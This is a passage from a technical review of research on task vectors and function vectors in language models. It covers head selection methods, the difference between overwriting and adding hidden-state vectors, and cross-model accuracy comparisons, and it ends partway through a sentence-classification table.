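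Pham and colleagues suggest that the model represents a task across many places, and that distributed injection reproduces this representation more accurately. That's plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gain was so small in GPT-J. The newer models, the use of instructions or the wider range of tasks could each explain the difference. Distributed injection also removes the need to choose a layer, which is an advantage even where accuracy is the same.

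### Selecting heads with gradients

Pham and colleagues also replaced the computationally heavy ranking with one based on backpropagation, the method developers use to train neural networks. One backward pass through the model estimates how much every internal quantity contributed to the output, so they don't have to patch the heads one by one. Plain gradients are often noisy because of non-linear steps such as normalisation, so Pham and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that corrects for these steps. AttnLRP starts from the model's score for the correct answer and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the score among the components that produced it.

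For each instruction, the researchers marked by hand the few words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". A head's score is the credit that goes to its attention from the last token $S$ to those words:

$$\rho^{h} = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(\mathcal{R}(A^{h}_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

$J$ is the set of marked positions, $A^{h}_{S,j}$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the credit, or relevance, assigned to that weight for the answer $y$.

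AttnLRP was about 500 times faster than the AIE on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, one graphics card processed 1,308 prompts a minute with AttnLRP, compared with 1.6 with the AIE. These timings exclude marking the words. The heads selected with AttnLRP also gave better vectors in all three models, with average accuracy up to 19.4 points higher.

Pham and colleagues suggest that AttnLRP is more accurate because it captures interactions between components, while patching tests each head in isolation. But when they chose a separate set of heads for each task, selection by indirect effect did about as well as selection by AttnLRP. The main weakness of selection by indirect effect may therefore be the averaging over tasks rather than the patching.

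Suppose one head has an effect of 0.30 on translation and none on the 17 other tasks. Averaged over all 18 tasks, its AIE is $0.30/18 \approx 0.017$, lower than that of a head with an effect of 0.02 on every task. A ranking over all tasks could therefore drop a head that translation depends on. This fits the results for individual tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, where translation and capitalisation worked to a meaningful degree only with the heads selected by AttnLRP.

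The two methods picked mostly different heads, and the few they shared were all in the middle layers.

### Learning a weight for every head

A function vector gives ten heads in GPT-J a weight of 1 and the other 438 a weight of 0. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, argue that heads probably contribute to different degrees, and that a hard cut-off may throw away small but useful contributions. They give every head its own weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ and build a separate vector for each layer from that layer's heads:

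$$v_\ell^{\,t} = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The model adds each of these vectors at its own layer. To find the weights, Saglam and colleagues run GPT-J on shuffled-label prompts with the vectors in place and use gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\big[-\log \tilde{f}(\tilde{p};\, v^t)[y]\big]$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the model with the vectors added. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training adjusts just 448 numbers for each task. They call the result a learnable task vector.

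They compared the learned vector with four other extraction methods on 15 tasks, each with a zero-shot prompt and a prompt of five shuffled examples. The learned vector had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and in 19 of them its lead over every other method was statistically significant. On zero-shot antonyms, for example, it reached 53.5%, compared with 35.2% for the function vector. The exception was the zero-shot task of finding a place name in a sentence, where the function vector did better.

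It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the weights, because the learned vector also uses every head and adds its parts at every layer, and either change might help on its own. It also had far more supervision, since training adjusts the weights directly to produce correct answers.

The training also takes a lot of compute. Each language task took about 120,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or about 31 million forward and backward passes through the model. That is around 150 times the number of runs in the AIE ranking for GPT-J, and that single ranking is used for every task.

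Saglam and colleagues offer some evidence that their method does more than fine-tune the model. They took small GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained to infer numerical functions from examples, and tested them on prompts longer than those seen in training, where the models normally fail. Learning 96 head weights restored much of the performance. Fine-tuning about 196,000 parameters with LoRA, a common method, did not notably improve it. This experiment shows that the averages contain useful information about the function. It is weaker evidence about word tasks in GPT-J, where the model fails for a different reason.

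We can't tell from the learned weights which heads carry a task. The weights all lay between −3 and 3, with no visible pattern. Saglam and colleagues initialized them from a standard normal distribution, which puts 99.7% of values in that range. Many weights may therefore have barely changed during training, perhaps because their heads hardly matter.

### Comparing a head with its usual output

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, pick heads without any shuffled-label prompts. They look for heads that behave unusually when the prompt demonstrates a task. From a large sample of ordinary text, they first estimate what each head normally outputs at a colon, based on its average attention to each type of token. They then subtract this estimate from the head's average output at the final colon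 of few-shot prompts:

$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathbf{z}_{X}^{\ell h}\big] - \hat{\mathbf{z}}^{\ell h}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_X^{\ell h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ on the few-shot prompt $X$, and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}^{\ell h}$ is the estimate from ordinary text. The heads with the longest difference vectors $r^{\ell h}$ go into the function vector. Once the estimates exist, ranking the heads takes one run of the model for each few-shot prompt.

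A second change that follows from the method is to sum the differences $r^{\ell h}$ instead of the heads' plain average outputs. Adler and colleagues tested each change separately on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using ten heads and a new AIE ranking for each task. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent on 120 test queries per task.

| Task | Heads by AIE, plain averages | Heads by AIE, differences | Heads by deviation, plain averages | Heads by deviation, differences |
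|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country to language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country to currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

Selection by deviation did well on antonyms and the past tense but failed completely on capitals and currencies. This is a risk with any method that doesn't intervene on the model, because a head can behave unusually on few-shot prompts without affecting the answer. It may, for example, be responding to the repetitive layout. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 by how far they depart from their estimates on ordinary text, five of the top twenty carried information about token positions. Patching avoids this problem because it scores a head only by its effect on the answer.

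With heads chosen by AIE, subtracting each head's usual output from its average raised accuracy on five of the six tasks and left it unchanged on capitals. One likely reason is that the zero-shot prompt also ends in a colon, so the heads there already add something close to their usual output, and adding the plain averages would supply that part twice. But this can't fully explain the results, because with heads chosen by deviation, the subtraction never helped and sometimes slightly reduced accuracy.

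In Gemma, the two rankings shared only two or three of their ten heads. The heads with the highest AIE were in layers 12 to 15, and those with the largest deviation were in layers 6 to 9. Vectors built from either set could produce antonyms for most queries, so a working function vector doesn't show that its heads are the only ones that carry the task. The rankings agreed more on GPT-J. Selection by deviation found four to seven of the ten heads in the Todd paper, and the resulting vectors were about equally accurate on all six tasks.

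## Why overwriting a hidden state differs from adding a vector to it

Hendel et al.'s task vectors and Todd et al.'s function vectors differ in which vector is extracted, how it is inserted, and at which layer. If one method transfers a task better than the other, any of these differences could be the reason. The layer average that Todd et al. tried first helps separate their effects, because it comes from the whole hidden state, like a task vector, but is added, like a function vector.

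| Vector | Source | Operation | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Whole hidden state, one prompt | Overwrite | Searched on a development set |
| Layer average | Whole hidden state, averaged over many prompts | Add | Fixed for the main comparison |
| Function vector | Outputs of selected heads, averaged over 100 prompts | Add | Fixed at about a third of the depth |

Function vectors are also usually averaged over prompts, unlike hidden-state task vectors, but they don't have to be. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sum the selected heads' outputs on a single prompt of three, five or ten demonstrations and use the result to induce the task on zero-shot prompts.

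Later papers don't always use the two names consistently. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a task vector as an average of the arrow's hidden states, added to a zero-shot run. That is the layer average in the table, but the paper credits both 2023 groups with discovering it. So a result about "task vectors" could come from either overwriting a hidden state or adding a vector to it.

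### What each operation leaves behind

Overwriting is a special case of adding. Write $h(x)$ for the last token's hidden state on a zero-shot prompt with query $x$. Replacing it with the task vector $\theta$ is the same as adding the difference between the two:

$$h(x) + \big(\theta - h(x)\big) = \theta$$

The difference $\theta - h(x)$ changes with the query, whereas a layer average or function vector is the same for every query.

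To see what the difference contains, it helps to split the hidden states into parts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, divide a hidden state into a part for the behaviour of interest, a part that all of the model's hidden states share, and noise. A similar split works here:

$$h(x) = b + q(x), \qquad \theta = b + t + q(x'), \qquad \bar{h} = b + t$$

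Here, $b$ is the common part, $t$ is the task part, and $q(x)$ is the part specific to the query. The dummy query is $x'$, and $\bar{h}$ is the layer average, in which the query parts cancel out. The equations assume that the parts combine by addition and that $b$ is the same on few-shot and zero-shot prompts, which can only be roughly true. Anything that few-shot prompts share and zero-shot prompts lack, such as the repeated layout, counts towards $t$.

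An ideal function vector would be exactly $t$. The three methods then give:

| Method | Hidden state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Overwriting with $\theta$ | $b + t + q(x')$ |
| Adding the layer average | $2b + t + q(x)$ |
| Adding an ideal function vector | $b + t + q(x)$ |

Overwriting the hidden state supplies the task and keeps the common part at its normal size, but it replaces the real query's information with the dummy query's, whereas adding a vector leaves the real query's information in place. After overwriting, later layers have to retrieve that information again from the real query's tokens.

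This is one reason overwriting should fail in late layers, since few layers remain to fetch the query again. It can't be the only reason late interventions fail, because function vectors also lose their effect about two thirds of the way through the network, even though adding them doesn't erase the query. Todd and colleagues argue that the vector has to trigger non-linear computations in the middle layers. If so, a vector inserted after those layers is too late, whether it is added to the hidden state or replaces it.

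The erasure can also be useful. Suppose the prompt demonstrates a different task, so that the last token's hidden state is $b + s + q(x)$, where $s$ represents that task. Overwriting removes $s$, while adding $t$ leaves both $s$ and $t$ in the hidden state. Overwriting should therefore do relatively well when the position holds misleading information, and relatively badly when it holds something the model needs, such as the context of a sentence.

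*Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) uses an operation between overwriting and adding. It mixes vectors extracted from demonstrations with the attention and MLP outputs for the current query. Each layer has four scalars, which weight the extracted vector and the model's own output separately for attention and the MLP. This is ordinary addition when the model's own outputs have weight 1, but when they have weight 0, the extracted vectors replace the layer's own contribution and only the running sum from earlier layers is kept. By default, the method mixes in the vectors at every token of the query, not just the last.

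### How large the common part is

Counting $b$ twice matters only if $b$ is large compared with $t$, and there is good evidence that it is. Researchers have found that hidden states in many models are offset from zero in a consistent direction. They call this anisotropy. Adler and colleagues found the offset so large that they subtract the mean before comparing hidden states, since otherwise most of them would look alike.

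Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states at layer 29 separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average pointed towards most strongly. All three averages gave the same top five words, "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful", because the component they shared outweighed the information about genre. After the researchers subtracted the model's average hidden state on ordinary text, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector towards "victorious" and "triumph".

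A function vector should contain much less of $b$. It is the sum of the outputs of only ten selected attention heads, whereas a hidden state after 12 layers of GPT-J is the sum of 205 vectors. This doesn't prove the claim, because a few components could account for most of $b$, but those components are unlikely to be mainly the selected heads.

A function vector probably still contains some of the common part, which is whatever the selected heads always output at a final colon. This would fit the gains Adler and colleagues got with high-AIE heads when they subtracted each head's usual output.

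Another way to remove $b$ is to add the average of $\theta - h(x)$ over many prompts. The common part drops out of each difference and the query parts cancel in the average, which leaves $t$. The average difference that Horiba and colleagues add works the same way.

### A two-dimensional example

This example illustrates the derivation with made-up numbers and ignores the query parts. Let the common part be $(10, 0)$ and the task part $(0, 2)$. The last token of the zero-shot prompt starts at $(10, 0)$. The task vector and the layer average are both $(10, 2)$, and the ideal function vector is $(0, 2)$.

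- Adding the layer average gives $(10,0) + (10,2) = (20, 2)$.
- Overwriting with the task vector gives $(10, 2)$.
- Adding the ideal function vector gives $(10,0) + (0,2) = (10, 2)$.

At first glance the layer average does no harm, since the task part is 2 in all three cases. But attention heads and MLPs read a normalised copy of the hidden state, which the model makes by dividing the vector by its overall size (some models also subtract the mean of its entries first). What counts for the later layers is therefore roughly the task part as a share of the vector's length:

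$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{20^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.10 \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.20$$

Adding the layer average thus leaves later layers with about half the task signal that they get from the other two methods.

### What scaling the vector changes

One remedy is to multiply the vector by a number $\alpha$ before inserting it. In the example, this affects the three methods very differently.

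| Method | Result at $\alpha = 1$ | Task share | Result at $\alpha = 5$ | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the layer average | (20, 2) | 0.10 | (60, 10) | 0.16 |
| Overwriting with the task vector | (10, 2) | 0.20 | (50, 10) | 0.20 |
| Adding an ideal function vector | (10, 2) | 0.20 | (10, 10) | 0.71 |

Scaling the layer average also scales its common part, so the task share can approach 0.20 but never exceed it. When $\alpha$ is very large, the original hidden state hardly matters, and adding the layer average gives a vector with nearly the same direction as overwriting would, but much longer. The extra length is also a problem because later components read a normalised input, so their outputs don't grow with the vector and can barely change it.

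Scaling a function vector can raise the task share well above what overwriting achieves. But $b$ and $q(x)$ then become relatively smaller, and the model presumably needs both to give a sensible answer, so accuracy will probably rise with $\alpha$ and then fall.

Todd and colleagues add their vector without rescaling it ($\alpha = 1$). Wang and colleagues try a range of scales at each of several layers, from 1 to 25 for Gemma 2 2B, from 1 to 30 for the two larger Gemma 2 models, and only from 1 to 4 for Llama 3.2 1B. These are the ranges they searched, not the best values, but they suggest that a scale that suits one model family can be far off in another. To steer stories, Jorgensen and colleagues multiplied their vector by 60 in GPT-2 Small but only by 3 in Llama 2 7B.

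The right scale for an added vector also depends on the layer. Adler and colleagues note that hidden states typically grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of a later hidden state. Moving a function vector from layer 9 to layer 15 without rescaling it probably weakens its effect. Overwriting avoids this problem because a task vector comes from the same layer where it replaces the hidden state, so it already has about the right length.

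This difference matters when interpreting a function vector's failure. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) concludes that task vectors and function vectors extract similar representations, but reports no success so far in using function vectors to induce zero-shot tasks in Gemma 3. The vector may have been too small relative to that model's hidden states. The problem could equally be the attention heads used to build the vector, so the failure alone is weak evidence that Gemma 3 lacks a function vector.

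### Which controls researchers have run

Jorgensen and colleagues ran a control that removes the common part of the layer average but keeps the source and the operation the same. Using GPT-J with the six main tasks and the zero-shot test from the Todd paper, they subtracted the model's average hidden state on ordinary text from the layer average and added the result at the last token. Subtracting the mean raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%.

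In the Todd comparison, the uncentred layer average reached only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts at layer 9. The same kind of vector reached 29.2% at layer 15 in the Jorgensen experiment, so the choice of layer seems to matter about as much as removing the common part. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate implementations. Even the centred vector scored below the function vector's 57.5% at layer 9, so selecting heads may help in ways that removing an average doesn't.

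Double counting may not explain the whole gain. Centring helped at most layers but not all. If the gain depended on the size of the common part, centring should help most in the layers where hidden states are most lopsided, but Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign of this. Centring also produced large improvements on country capitals and translation into French but only minor ones on the other four tasks, a pattern that the simple split into $b$, $t$ and $q(x)$ doesn't predict. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) nevertheless applies centring to layer averages from few-shot prompts and describes it as an important improvement for methods that add vectors.

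Ordinary text rarely ends in a colon that calls for a one-word answer, so subtracting the average hidden state over ordinary text leaves in whatever is typical of that final colon. Subtracting the average over few-shot prompts from many tasks would remove this too, and keep only what distinguishes one task from the others. The closest example is *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which centres hidden states on the mean of several class means, but its classes are concepts, not few-shot tasks. Apparently nobody has published this control for few-shot tasks.

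The mean over tasks contains the few-shot layout and the cue to answer briefly, which zero-shot prompts lack. Subtracting this mean might therefore help on shuffled-label prompts but help less, or even hurt, on zero-shot ones.

**Scaling the function vector.** Wang and colleagues have done this, but their measure of a vector's quality is its highest accuracy over all the layers and scales they try:

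$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\max}(v) = \max_{\ell,\,\alpha}\ \mathrm{Acc}^{(\ell,\alpha)}(v)$$

This is a sensible way to measure a vector's best performance, but it doesn't separate the benefit of scaling from that of choosing the layer. It also favours a vector with two adjustable settings over a task vector with one. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts and choose the settings using queries excluded from the final score.

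*Everything Everywhere All at Once* overwrites the hidden state with a single vector averaged over 100 prompts, so overwriting can work, but the study wasn't designed to compare it with adding. Neither Hendel and colleagues nor Todd and colleagues ran that comparison.

Two versions of this experiment would answer most of the question. The first would compare overwriting with $\bar{h}$ to overwriting with $\theta$ at the same layer, which would show how much the traces of the dummy query and of particular demonstrations reduce accuracy. The second would compare overwriting with $\bar{h}$ to adding $\bar{h} - b$ at the same layer, which would isolate the effect of the operation. By the derivation, overwriting gives $b + t$ and adding gives $b + t + q(x)$, so any difference in accuracy would come from erasing or keeping the query's information. Both tests need only hidden states that the existing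 methods collect, but there seems to be no published result for either.

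## Which vector restores more accuracy on zero-shot prompts

The two original papers report different results for whole hidden states, but both can be right because they inserted the states differently. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the model's hidden state with a single hidden state from a few-shot prompt and kept around 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy. Todd and colleagues averaged hidden states over many prompts and added the average to the model's hidden state on zero-shot prompts, which barely helped. Their function vector, added in the same way, restored more than half of the lost accuracy.

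Later studies ran both methods on the same models, with mixed results. On single-word tasks, overwriting does better than function vectors used close to their default settings, but worse when researchers search widely over the function vectors' strength and number of heads. On sentence classification, overwriting is clearly more accurate in the results below, though neither method comes close to few-shot accuracy.

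### Adding the layer average or the function vector

Todd and colleagues compared the layer average with the function vector on the six main tasks in GPT-J, adding each vector at layer 9. They also tested the function vector on Llama 2 70B and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Few-shot accuracy is 100% by construction, so the "gap closed" is the gain from the vector divided by the difference between 100% and unaided accuracy.

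| Model | Vector added | Shuffled-label accuracy | Gap closed | Zero-shot accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1 | – | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-J | Layer average | 79.5 | 66 | 9.5 | 4 |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8 | 85 | 57.5 | 55 |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5 | – | 6.7 | – |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7 | 86 | 57.1 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3 | – | 8.2 | – |
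| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5 | 93 | 83.8 | 82 |

The function vector restores more accuracy than the layer average on both shuffled-label and zero-shot prompts, but by very different margins. With shuffled labels, the layer average closes two thirds of the gap. On zero-shot prompts, the layer average gains four points, only about twice the standard deviation over the five random seeds (1.8 points).

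It is a little odd that the layer average fails on zero-shot prompts. The average comes from intact few-shot prompts, so it should contain the information that zero-shot prompts lack about the layout, the kind of answer, and the relation between inputs and outputs. Missing information therefore seems an unlikely cause. The problem could be the choice of layer, or it could be that adding the average to a hidden state duplicates the part that all hidden states share.

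Fixing the layer at 9 makes the layer average look much worse than it can be. On antonyms, the layer average scored 24.3% at layer 12, half the function vector's 48.2% at its usual layer. In the main comparison, it scored only a sixth as high as the function vector. Jorgensen and colleagues also got much better results than 9.5% at layer 15, especially after centring. The function vector still scored higher than all these variants.

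The comparison supports only the claim that, when a vector is added, the selected heads' outputs make a better vector than the whole hidden state. It doesn't test the Hendel procedure, which overwrites the hidden state. Todd and colleagues describe the Hendel work as a study of the causal effects of hidden states similar to their layer average. That fairly describes where the vector comes from, but a reader could mistake the 9.5% for a score for overwriting.

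The function vector is also much less effective without demonstrations than with shuffled labels, closing 55% of the gap rather than 85% in GPT-J. Part of the reason is probably that heads are ranked on shuffled-label prompts, which gives little weight to whether they supply the layout or answer type. The shortfall is smaller in Llama 2 70B, but size alone doesn't predict it, since GPT-NeoX scores about the same as GPT-J with over three times as many parameters.

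The six main tasks are somewhat favourable to the method. On 34 additional tasks, GPT-J with a function vector averaged 46.1% on zero-shot prompts and 80.4% with shuffled labels, both 10 to 11 points lower than on the main tasks. Llama 2 70B, also with a function vector, averaged 74.2% on zero-shot prompts, about ten points lower than on the main tasks, and 93.0% with shuffled labels, fewer than four points lower.

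### The two papers' GPT-J scores side by side

Both papers tested GPT-J on several closely matching tasks, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods, each in its own paper's set-up. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of these tasks. The antonym and past-tense scores for overwriting are approximate.

| Task | Few-shot accuracy, all queries | Overwriting, all queries | Share of few-shot accuracy kept | Function vector, only queries answered correctly few-shot |
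|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 80 | 72 | 90 | 83 |
| Antonym | 78 | 68 | 87 | 48 |
| English to French | 54 | 34 | 63 | 45 |
| Present to past tense | 96 | 76 | 79 | 20 |

Overwriting has the higher share on every task, by a small margin for capitals and a very large one for the past tense. But the last two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because their test queries differ.

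#### What filtering does to the numbers

Todd and colleagues test only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so their score is the share of few-shot successes that the function vector preserves. Hendel and colleagues test all queries. Dividing their task-vector accuracy by their few-shot accuracy gives a more generous number, because the task vector's correct answers may include some on queries that the few-shot prompt gets wrong.

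One can work out how much this could matter. Write $s$ for the accuracy with demonstrations and $v$ for the accuracy with the vector, both over all queries. The queries that both runs get right can't outnumber the correct answers in either run. They also can't make up less than $v + s - 1$ of the total, because otherwise there would be more correct queries than queries. The share $r$ of few-shot successes that the vector preserves must then satisfy

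$$\frac{\max(0,\; v+s-1)}{s} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{\min(v,\,s)}{s}$$

For capitals, $v = 0.72$ and $s = 0.80$, so $r$ is somewhere between $0.52/0.80 = 65\%$ and $0.72/0.80 = 90\%$. The same calculation for all four tasks gives these ranges:

| Task | Overwriting, possible share of few-shot successes kept | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 65 to 90 | 83 |
| Antonym | 59 to 87 | 48 |
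| English to French | 0 to 63 | 45 |
| Present to past tense | 75 to 79 | 20 |

Filtering could account for the whole difference on capitals and French, where the function vector's score falls inside the range. Even in the case least favourable to overwriting, it leads by 55 points on the past tense and 11 on antonyms, so filtering can't explain all of the difference on those tasks.

The true shares are probably near the top of each range, since queries that are easy with demonstrations tend to be easy with a vector too. When Todd and colleagues repeated their GPT-J test without the filter, accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks.

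#### How precise the scores are

Nearly all the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report for the vector and for few-shot prompts are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they used 50 test queries per task. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or six to seven points. The 11-point lead on antonyms is therefore not secure.

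Overwriting also scored high on antonyms and the past tense in models other than GPT-J, which makes the GPT-J results more believable. It gave the right antonym 72% of the time in Pythia 6.9B, compared with 74% from demonstrations, and 74% of the time in LLaMA 7B, compared with 70%. For the past tense, Pythia 6.9B scored 88% with the vector and 96% with demonstrations, and LLaMA 13B scored 100% and 98%.

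The function-vector scores also vary between experiments. Todd and colleagues report these per-task figures in a separate experiment, where the average including the two remaining tasks is 52.2%, about five points below the 57.5% in the main comparison. Saglam and colleagues, also working with GPT-J, measured 35.2% for the function vector on zero-shot antonyms, 13 points below the figure in the table. Scores can therefore differ by ten points or so between studies even when the model, task and method are nominally the same.

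#### Other differences between the set-ups

The two groups made different choices at almost every step.

| | Overwriting | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the zero-shot prompt | A word and an arrow | "Q:" with the word, then "A:" |
| Layer | The best one on development queries | Layer 9 for every task |
| Data behind the vector | One few-shot prompt | 100 prompts of ten demonstrations |
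| Answers of several tokens | Excluded | Correct if the first token is right |
| English–French word list | Frequent words with automatic translations | Dictionary pairs without cognates |

The layer search favours overwriting, and the word list for translation probably does too. Todd and colleagues made their test harder by removing cognates, words that look alike in both languages and that a model can often translate by copying the input. The larger number of prompts should favour the function vector, since averaging removes the traces of particular words.

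The layout matters because it affects the model's accuracy without an added vector. In the Hendel experiments, GPT-J gave the right antonym 43% of the time after prompts like "happy →". In the Todd experiments, its accuracy without a vector averaged 5.5% over six tasks, so its accuracy on antonyms could have been at most $6 \times 5.5 = 33\%$, even if it had failed every query on the other five tasks. An arrow after an adjective seems to be a stronger hint than a blank after "A:".

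If we count only the gain over the unaided score, overwriting closes 87% of the gap on capitals, about 71% on antonyms and 50% on French. These figures are lower than the retained shares in the table, especially for antonyms and French, but still respectable.

The unaided score is also an imperfect baseline for overwriting. Overwriting discards what the early layers computed at the arrow, which may include some of the model's tendency to answer with an antonym. A better baseline would be the accuracy after overwriting with a hidden state that contains no task, such as one from a shuffled-label prompt. The unaided prompt is the natural baseline for an added vector, because addition leaves the existing hidden state in place.

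The difference on the past tense is too large for any of these details to explain easily. At least part of it comes from how Todd and colleagues inserted the information, because accuracy improved when they added each head's output at its own layer instead of adding the total at layer 9. The selected heads may also carry little information about this task, but the 20% is a poor estimate of how much they carry.

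### Both methods on many models

Comparing both vectors within one study avoids some of these problems. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether function vectors and task vectors work beyond the few models in the original papers. They applied function vectors to 36 models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions. They tested task vectors on 29 of these, leaving out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of changes in the software library that runs the models.

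The tasks were antonyms, the past tense, country capitals, and translation between English and other European languages. For each combination of model and task, the researchers inserted the vector at each layer in turn, took the best zero-shot accuracy, and divided it by the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which this ratio exceeded a given level.

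| Method | More than 50% of few-shot accuracy | More than 75% | More than 90% | More than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, near-default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |
| Function vector, wide search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |

Task vectors failed to exceed half of few-shot accuracy in 31% of combinations. Function vectors failed in 53% near their default settings and in 24% after a wide search. Da Silva and colleagues use a stricter 90% threshold for their headline result, which raises the failure rates to 65% for task vectors and to 80% and 48% for function vectors. The original papers, which tested fewer models, give the impression that failure is much rarer.

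#### How much the search helps function vectors

The order of the three rows depends on tuning. A task vector has only one setting, the layer. In the wide search, Da Silva and colleagues also varied the number of heads (eight values from 2 to 1,024) and multiplied the vector by eight different strengths from 0.5 to 64. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the number of settings for the function vector is

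$$32 \text{ layers} \times 8 \text{ head counts} \times 8 \text{ strengths} = 2{,}048$$

compared with 32 for the task vector.

They then report the highest accuracy among these settings, measured on the same 50 test pairs. This overstates how well the chosen setting would do on new words, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The bias is surely much smaller than it would be with 2,048 independent tries, since neighbouring settings behave alike and many don't work at all. It still affects both methods, and function vectors more. The 76% and the 69% therefore don't show that a tuned function vector transfers better in general, though the wider leads at the higher levels are stronger evidence that it does.

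The near-default row is a closer match. It also includes the search over layers, but it fixes the strength at 1 and allows only two head counts (2 or 16 in smaller models, 2 or 64 in larger ones). This still gives function vectors slightly more room for tuning than task vectors, yet they restore less accuracy at every level, with a gap of 22 points at the lowest and 4 at the highest.

Even this comparison isn't neutral, because a function vector's default strength suits some models better than others, while a task vector needs no rescaling. That is a practical advantage of overwriting the hidden state, but it is weaker evidence about which vector contains more information about the task.

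The number of heads matters just as much. Da Silva and colleagues report that, on the country-capital task, the function vector for Mistral 7B v0.3 had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. GPT-J nearly reached its best score on the same task with two of its 448 heads. Across all the models, translation out of English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer, while the other tasks did well with relatively few. A head count chosen for GPT-J can therefore make the method look much worse in another model.

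#### Patterns across models and tasks

Translation from English into another language was hard to induce with function vectors in many models. Hendel and colleagues had seen a similar weakness with overwriting in GPT-J and the smaller Pythia models. Pythia 6.9B kept 60% of its few-shot accuracy when translating from English to French, and 89% from French to English. The LLaMA models kept 83 to 93% from English to French. Since the problem occurs with both kinds of vector, it seems to depend more on the model and task than on the extraction method.

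Task vectors were more stable in larger models, and they worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters on which Da Silva and colleagues tested them. Training a model to follow instructions improved the average results for function vectors, especially those built from many attention heads, but worsened the average results for task vectors. The researchers suggest that this training may spread access to the task information over more of the network. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and it wouldn't by itself explain why task vectors, which overwrite a whole hidden state, do worse.

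Task vectors also depend heavily on the layer. Their accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across all layers, and the range of layers that worked varied widely between models and tasks. Someone who copied a layer number from one model to another could easily conclude that the method had failed.

#### What the failure rates leave uncertain

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that both methods rest on flawed assumptions about how well the mechanisms generalise. This is well supported as a warning to people who want to steer arbitrary models, but the figures are weaker evidence about which method works better.

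The study describes 11 tasks, but its appendix reports function-vector results for nine. It took its code and data from both original papers, so the two vectors were probably tested with different word lists and prompt layouts. The function vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations and the task vectors from prompts with five, but both were compared with five-shot accuracy. Ten demonstrations gave only marginally better accuracy than five, so the extra demonstrations give function vectors a small advantage at most.

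The measure also counts accuracy that the model reaches without a vector. In the Hendel experiments, GPT-J scores 43% on antonyms without a vector, which is 55% of its few-shot score of 78%, so a vector that did nothing would still pass the table's 50% level. Most tasks have far lower scores without a vector, and the higher levels can't be affected much. Still, the 50% column is the least trustworthy of the four, and the 69% figure may slightly overstate how well overwriting works.

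### Sentence classification

Kwon and colleagues compared the methods on a different type of task, using the eight text classification benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of their models with zero-shot prompts (ZS), the function vector (FV), the task vector (TV) and few-shot prompts with 30 demonstrations (FS).

| Benchmark | Llama 2 13B: ZS | FV | TV | FS | Llama 3.1 8B: ZS | FV | TV | FS |
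|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 74 | 74 | 80 | 88 | 75 | 76 | 81 | 87 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 76 | 76 | 81 | 97 | 69 | 69 | 83 | 98 |
| Hate speech (HateSpeech18) | 55 | 54 | 71 | 77 | 61 | 63 | 68 | 74 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 61 | 62 | 83 | 94 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67 | 72 | 83 | 95 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 94 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 21 | 21 | 34 | 47 | 26 | 26 | 35 | 48 |
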